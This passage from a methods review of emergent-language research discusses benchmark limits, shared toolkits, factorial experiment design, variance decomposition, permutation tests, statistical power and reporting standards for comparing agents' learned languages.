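In 411 extra runs with randomly chosen settings, the benchmark score (lower is better) had a correlation of −0.57 with entropy and −0.40 with accuracy. Entropy takes seconds to calculate, so the researchers also tried selecting languages for high entropy alone. The results were good but clearly worse than those from the direct search. Low entropy seems to rule out a good score, but high entropy does not guarantee one, since random symbols have the highest possible entropy and the worst score.

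Even the best emergent languages differed visibly from human ones in their word frequencies. Human languages have a long tail of rare words, whereas in the emergent languages many symbols were about equally common and the rest hardly occurred.

### Text without meanings

XferBench can't measure whether a language is compositional, because its input contains no meanings. Languages P and X from the four-object world use the same four messages, 00, 01, 10 and 11. If all four objects are equally common, the two languages produce the same kind of corpus, so the benchmark would give them the same score, even though P's topsim is 1 and X's is −0.5. The same is true of the attribute code and the scrambled code in the eight-object world.

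Each symbol in the corpus from P would be 0 or 1 with equal probability regardless of what came before, like a series of coin flips. Boldt and Mortensen point out that a perfectly compositional language can therefore be very poor pretraining material if all attribute values are equally common. This may help explain why topsim did not predict transfer. A code with separate symbols for each attribute, in a fixed order, would be less random, since its first symbol always comes from a different set than its second.

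ELCC has the same limitation. It contains messages without the objects they describe, so researchers can't use it to calculate topsim or posdis, or to find morphemes with CSAR. To do so, they would have to rerun the included code and record the objects as well.

A second transfer test by Yao and colleagues takes meaning into account by pairing messages with images. They trained a network to produce the sender's message for each image, then trained it further to write English captions. With 5,000 human captions, this pretraining raised CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, from 30.8 to 35.7. Pretraining on English captions instead raised it to 48.0. With the full set of about 500,000 captions, neither kind of pretraining helped much. The test cannot be applied to games without images.

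As Boldt and Mortensen say, usefulness for pretraining is also not the only meaningful sense of quality, or necessarily the best. The benchmark doesn't test whether a language works for new objects or whether a new partner can learn it quickly, which may matter more for agents that have to coordinate. Even for pretraining, results from a small model may not carry over to today's much larger ones.

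### Shared software

Other tools standardize the experiments or how scores are calculated. The most widely known is EGG (Emergence of lanGuage in Games), which Kharitonov and colleagues introduced in 2019. It provides ready-made referential and reconstruction games, agents and training methods, including REINFORCE and Gumbel-softmax. Both the basic games in ELCC and the 2025 search use it. Denamganaï and Walker released ReferentialGym, a similar framework for referential games, in 2020 and proposed common names for the games' many variants.

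*Emergent Language Analysis Toolkit* (Lipinski, 2023) is a library for measuring languages that already exist. It takes a list of messages and a matching list of objects, and calculates topsim, posdis, bosdis, entropy and several other measures. The library of metrics that Peters planned in 2025 does not appear to be available yet.

Sharing a library removes accidental differences between studies, but its users also adopt its conventions. Lipinski took or adapted most of the basic measures from EGG and from the code of Kuciński and colleagues, whose published topsim scores probably include pairs of identical objects. Before comparing a score from the library with one from another program, researchers should run both on a tiny language whose score they can calculate by hand. For X, a topsim of 0.5 instead of −0.5 would mean that a program counts these pairs.

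## Designing studies that can compare emergent languages

A benchmark such as XferBench gives every language the same test, but explaining why one set-up scores higher than another takes experiments designed for comparison. In *Recommendations for Systematic Research on Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen (2022) found that most work in the field had been exploratory, introducing new problems, techniques and phenomena. They call for systematic research, which shows measurable improvement on earlier work. The requirements for such research depend on whether its goal is scientific or practical.

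Scientific work needs a theoretical model, meaning a small set of explicit assumptions that yields predictions. One example is Resnick and colleagues' hypothesis that compositional languages emerge only within a certain range of network sizes. It predicts that a network just above the lower limit will develop a more compositional code than one just below it. If an experiment contradicts a prediction, as when they found no upper limit, researchers know that some assumption has to change.

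A plan to "investigate the effect of message length on topsim" makes no prediction, so no result can contradict it. Boldt and Mortensen found hypotheses in only about half of recent papers, and some of those hypotheses came from intuition or from analogies with other fields.

Practical work needs a precise problem, a metric for how well a solution solves it, and shared data and methods. Compositionality scores usually fail as such metrics because no problem definition limits how researchers may raise them. If a high topsim were the only goal, researchers could program a perfect code into the sender.

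A study of how metrics respond to settings should start from predictions. For example, the proof by Kuciński and colleagues implies that noise should no longer favor compositional codes if agents earn a reward only when they get every attribute right.

### Crossing the factors

In a factorial experiment, researchers train agents under every combination of the factors they want to study. A modest version could use objects with four attributes of ten values each, messages of six symbols, and these factors:

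| Factor | First level | Second level |
|---|---|---|
| Game | referential | reconstruction |
| Vocabulary | 10 symbols | 100 symbols |
| Learning algorithm | REINFORCE | Gumbel-softmax |
| Architecture | LSTM | Transformer |

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 conditions, each run with many seeds. All conditions use the same training objects and the same final tests.

Researchers need to tune the learning rate separately in each condition, using the same number of trials for each and seeds that are excluded from the results. Boldt and Mortensen warned in their 2025 search for good settings that gains from better tuning can otherwise be mistaken for the benefit of a new design.

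Starting from a standard set-up and changing one factor at a time takes less compute, but it fails when the effect of one factor depends on another. In the noise experiments by Kuciński and colleagues, topsim without noise averaged 0.79 with both five and eight symbols. Noise of 0.20 raised it to 0.80 with five symbols and to 0.86 with eight. Researchers who started from five symbols without noise would measure a gain of 0.01 from noise and none from the larger alphabet. They would then expect about 0.80 from both changes together, instead of the actual 0.86.

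Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *GlossoGen*, ran a factorial experiment with language-model agents. One agent saw the symptoms of a fictional alien patient, and the other knew the treatments. The researchers tested three models, each with two message budgets (150 or 2,000 characters) and with or without a discussion between rounds, in which the agents could agree on conventions. They ran each of the 12 conditions ten times, for a total of 120 runs.

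They used the messages' perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model, to measure how far the messages departed from English. A tight budget and the discussions both raised perplexity, and the budget had a larger effect when the agents could hold discussions (p = 0.023). An experiment that varied the budget only among agents without discussions would have underestimated its effect.

### Dividing the variance

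A factorial experiment also shows how much of the variation in a metric comes from each factor. With two factors, the score of one run is

score = overall average + effect of A + effect of B + interaction of A and B + effect of the seed

The interaction is the part of a condition's average that the sum of the separate effects of A and B doesn't account for. If every condition has the same number of runs, the variances of the four effects add up to the total variance.

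For the noise example, the published confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 0.15 between seeds with five symbols. If the spread is similar with eight symbols, the variance divides as follows:

| Source | Variance of topsim | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (0 or 0.20) | 0.0004 | 1.6% |
| Alphabet (5 or 8) | 0.0002 | 0.9% |
| Interaction | 0.0002 | 0.9% |
| Seed | 0.0234 | 96.5% |

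We can therefore learn almost nothing about a condition from a single run. The averages are more informative, but even with 100 seeds per condition, the interaction of 0.06 is only about twice its standard error. It also comes from one of several noise levels that could have served as the example, so it needs confirmation.

This analysis has a precedent in research on disentanglement, which studies whether networks represent properties such as color and shape separately. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, a 2018 study, used regression to divide the variance of several scores. According to *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the researchers trained over 12,000 models with six methods, seven datasets and 50 seeds. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance on average, and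 seeds and other settings mattered more.

The shares depend on which levels the researchers choose. A study that compared noise levels of 0 and 0.02 would find a smaller share for noise than one that compared 0 and 0.20, even with identical agents. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) describes choosing six values of the main setting for each method in advance, because adding values after seeing the results would have biased the study.

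For emergent languages, the variance has to be divided separately for each metric. If vocabulary size explains 30% of the variance in bosdis and 2% in posdis, studies with different vocabulary sizes may be roughly comparable on posdis but not on bosdis.

### Planted languages

Dividing the variance shows how strongly a metric responds to a factor, but not whether the language has changed. To find out, researchers can write messages with a known structure themselves and score them with the same program. Earlier tests with constructed languages mostly checked whether a metric detects a given structure. For this purpose, researchers have to apply the same rules in every experimental condition.

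Suppose the agents' topsim averages 0.60 with the small vocabulary and 0.45 with the large one. If topsim also drops by 0.15 for planted languages with the same rules and the same share of irregular messages, the formula alone can explain the change. If the planted languages' score stays the same, the agents' languages probably did become less regular.

A perfect code is not enough for this comparison, because a metric may treat perfect and irregular languages differently. A better set varies one property in steps:

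- the share of objects with arbitrary messages
- the number of synonyms for each value
- the share of messages with a changed word order
- the number of attributes left out

*How Non-Linguistic Is the Indus Sign System?* (2026) applies a similar method to an undeciphered ancient script. The study generated 100 artificial collections of texts for each class of sign system and checked whether the real script's score fell outside the middle 95% of the artificial scores. It then repeated the comparison with other generator settings to check that the result did not depend on one arbitrary choice.

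Known structure is also necessary for choosing between methods of analysis. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* applied its own algorithm and a second program, Morfessor, to the same emergent languages. The results differed, but nobody could tell which program had done better because the true morphemes were unknown.

Another control is a condition in which the property can't exist. Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2023), in *It's About Time*, studied whether agents develop messages that mean something like "the same object as four rounds ago". Their metric is the share of a message's uses that coincide with such a repetition. But if 75% of the objects are repeats, an ordinary description of an object will score about 75%. The researchers therefore counted only messages that scored 100%, and included a game without repetitions, where the metric correctly stayed at 0%.

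One study crossed three architectures, two training objectives and two training games, with ten seeds for each configuration. No run with the standard architecture developed a message that referred to the past, while at least 97% of runs did when the network processed the objects as a sequence. An extra training objective that rewarded the agents for recognizing repetitions made no difference. If the threshold for identifying such messages had been below 75%, the standard agents could have seemed to refer to the past too.

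Planted languages contain only the structures that researchers think of. A series of them can show how the metric responds to familiar irregularities, but not whether it misses some other kind of rule that agents invent.

### Languages with equal success

Two conditions can differ in topsim just because agents in one have learned less of the task. If researchers save the agents at regular intervals during training, they can compare languages both after equal training and at equal success, for example when a newly trained receiver first reaches 90% accuracy on held-out objects.

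If one algorithm's topsim is 0.10 higher at the end of training but not at equal accuracy, the difference probably comes from learning the task faster or better. If the difference remains at equal accuracy, the algorithm has a further effect on structure. Some runs will never reach 90% accuracy, so both analyses belong in the paper, along with the number of runs excluded.

Languages with equal accuracy can also differ in what they convey. With four attributes of ten values, a code that conveys three attributes perfectly and omits the fourth has an average accuracy of 77.5% per attribute. So does a code that conveys each attribute correctly 77.5% of the time. But the receiver gets all four right for 10% of objects with the first code, and for 36% with the second if the errors are independent. Matching languages on each attribute's accuracy, not only the average, would distinguish these two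 codes.

### What a permutation test compares

Topsim for 100 objects uses 4,950 pairs, but the sender has written only 100 messages. Each message appears in 99 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations, and one odd message changes 99 distances.

The usual significance test for a correlation does not allow for this and assumes a standard error of about 0.014. That is about right in a complete symbolic world, because every object has the same set of distances to the others. Collections of photographs are less even, since some pictures differ from all the rest. If differences of this kind account for half of the variation in both sets of distances, the true standard deviation under chance is about 0.05. A topsim of 0.04 would then be ordinary, though it would be highly significant under the usual test.

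The Mantel test avoids this problem. *Evaluating Time Awareness and Cross-modal Active Perception of Large Models* (2026) uses it to compare the paths of agents with the positions of objects. For messages and objects, it works like this:

1. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of distances.
2. Randomly reassign the messages to the objects, keeping each message whole.
3. Calculate the correlation again.
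4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often 1,000 times.
5. Take the share of reassignments whose correlation is at least as far from zero as the original one. This is the p-value.

Reassigning whole messages preserves the dependence between distances that share a message. Shuffling the 4,950 distances separately would destroy this dependence and understate how much results vary by chance.

In the four-object world, where a third of the codes are perfect, even language P has a p-value of 1/3, which isn't statistically significant. The same idea works for other scores. For example, Samiei and colleagues used 1,000 shuffles to test whether senders and receivers represented messages more similarly than expected by chance.

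The Mantel test compares a single language with chance rather than comparing training methods. Lazaridou and colleagues found that topsim was significantly above chance (p < 0.01) for all three message lengths, with scores from 0.13 to 0.26. Similar concepts therefore tended to get similar messages at every length, but this doesn't show that longer messages cause a higher topsim, because new seeds might change the ranking of the scores.

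To compare methods, researchers have to treat each training run as one observation. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* did this with ten seeds per method, repeatedly shuffling the scores between methods. One addition to the training raised topsim by 0.026 on a set of images (p < 0.05). With three runs per method, there are only 20 ways to divide the six scores into two groups, so a two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.10. Adding objects or reassigning messages more times can't make up for having too few runs.

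Several measurements from the same run aren't independent either. Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured 15 simulations with language models over several rounds and used a mixed-effects model that gives each simulation its own starting level. With such a model, researchers can report how much variance the factors explain alone (marginal R²) and together with the differences between simulations (conditional R²).

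Studies with many factors and metrics also need to allow for false positives. When no effect exists, twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. Lipinski and colleagues used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, then raises the threshold slightly for each successively larger p-value.

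### How many runs

The number of runs depends on the spread between seeds and the smallest difference worth detecting. For two conditions with standard deviation σ and a difference δ, the usual approximation is

runs per condition = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a difference of 0.05 when the standard deviation is 0.10 requires 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 / 0.05)², or about 63 runs per condition. With the standard deviation of 0.15 from the noise experiments, it requires about 141.

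Most studies have far fewer runs. *Structural Inductive Biases in Emergent Communication* (2020) reported topsim over five seeds, and *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) used ten runs per condition. With ten runs per condition and a standard deviation of 0.10, a study is likely to detect only differences of about 0.125 or more. A true difference of 0.05 would reach significance about one time in five. When it did, the published difference would be at least about 0.09, nearly twice the true one.

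A factorial experiment needs fewer runs than changing one factor at a time. With four two-level factors, it has 16 conditions, and eight seeds per condition give 128 runs, 64 at each level of each factor. That is enough to detect an average effect of 0.05 for all four factors. Changing one factor at a time would take five conditions with 63 runs each, or 315 runs. Interactions require a larger factorial experiment. Detecting that one factor's effect is 0.05 larger at one level of another factor takes about four times as many runs, or 32 per condition.

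Research on reinforcement learning has faced the same problem. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and drew smaller samples from these runs. Papers usually relied on three to ten runs, but reliable median scores required 50 to 100. One algorithm was probably better than another despite having a lower published score. Another published advantage came partly from a different way of choosing which score to report.

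Agarwal and colleagues recommend confidence intervals over significance tests, since a non-significant result does not show that two methods are equal. For example, Lipinski and colleagues found no significant differences between architectures in posdis or bosdis, but a confidence interval would show how large a difference is still consistent with the data. With 63 runs and a standard deviation of 0.10 in each condition, the 95% interval extends about 0.035 to each side of the measured difference.

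They also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the scores before averaging. If 20% of runs fail to develop a usable language, this measure may leave out all of them, so studies of emergent languages should report the failure rate alongside it. Their probability of improvement is easier to apply to emergent languages. It is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of another. If two methods' mean scores differ by 0.05 and both have a standard deviation of 0.10, the better method has only a 64% chance of winning such a comparison.

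Confidence intervals don't show how much individual runs differ, because they shrink as the number of runs grows. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 tasks. Only about 32% of the distributions were compatible with a normal distribution, and some had two peaks. In one task, the range of one standard deviation around the mean missed the 30% of runs that had failed. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

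The spread across runs matters for languages too. In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, topsim rose to an average of 0.59 with regular receiver resets and fell to 0.51 without them, yet the best language without resets scored 0.83. With only ten runs, the 5th and 95th percentiles are close to the lowest and highest scores, so plotting every run is simpler.

### What to report and what it costs

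Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reviewed 75 papers on agents that learn to cooperate. A third of the papers gave no measure of uncertainty. Published results for the same algorithm on the same task differed widely, even when the software version and training time matched. The researchers also reanalyzed a comparison in which one algorithm had clearly beaten another on 14 tasks, and found that the difference disappeared on a subset of six. A study of emergent languages could mislead in the same way if researchers chose the object worlds after seeing the results.

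Gorsane and colleagues propose ten training runs as a default, with 95% intervals, fixed sets of tasks, equal tuning budgets and public data for every run. Ten runs are enough for large effects, or for average effects in a factorial experiment, but not for small differences between two conditions. For emergent languages, a report should include:

- the prediction, the factors and their levels, all fixed before the main runs
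- the objects, the split between training and test, and the number and choice of distractors
- the vocabulary size, message length and treatment of end markers
- the networks, the learning algorithm, and how the researchers tuned and stopped training
- the exact formula for each metric, including distances, self-pairs, unused symbols, and whether messages are sampled or greedy
- each metric's chance level and ceiling, and its scores for the planted languages
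- the number of runs started, failed and left out, with results for all runs and for runs at equal success
- the score of every run, with intervals for the differences between conditions
- the code and the messages, paired with the objects they describe

With the messages and objects, other researchers can calculate a new metric or correct an old one without training the agents again.

For simple games, the cost is moderate. One run of the referential game in the 2025 search by Boldt and Mortensen took 5 to 40 minutes on a single graphics card (GPU). At that speed, the experiment with 16 conditions would take:

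| Seeds per condition | Runs | GPU-hours | Detects a difference of 0.05 in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 11–85 | the average effect of a factor |
| 32 | 512 | 43–341 | the interaction of two factors |
| 63 | 1,008 | 84–672 | any two single conditions |

These figures assume a standard deviation of 0.10. Boldt and Mortensen estimate that all the experiments for their paper took about 5,500 GPU-hours, and even the largest version would need only about an eighth of that. Ten tuning trials per condition would add 160 runs, and training new receivers for every language would add more. Scoring planted languages takes almost no compute, because no sender has to learn them.

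Large image games take much longer per run, and every additional two-level factor doubles the number of conditions. Ten such factors have 1,024 combinations. A fractional design trains agents on a carefully chosen subset, such as 64 of them. With two seeds for each, 128 runs are enough to estimate the average effect of all ten factors separately from any interaction between two of them. But the design can't separate some of those interactions from one another, so the factors that seem to matter need a smaller follow-up experiment that tests every combination of them.
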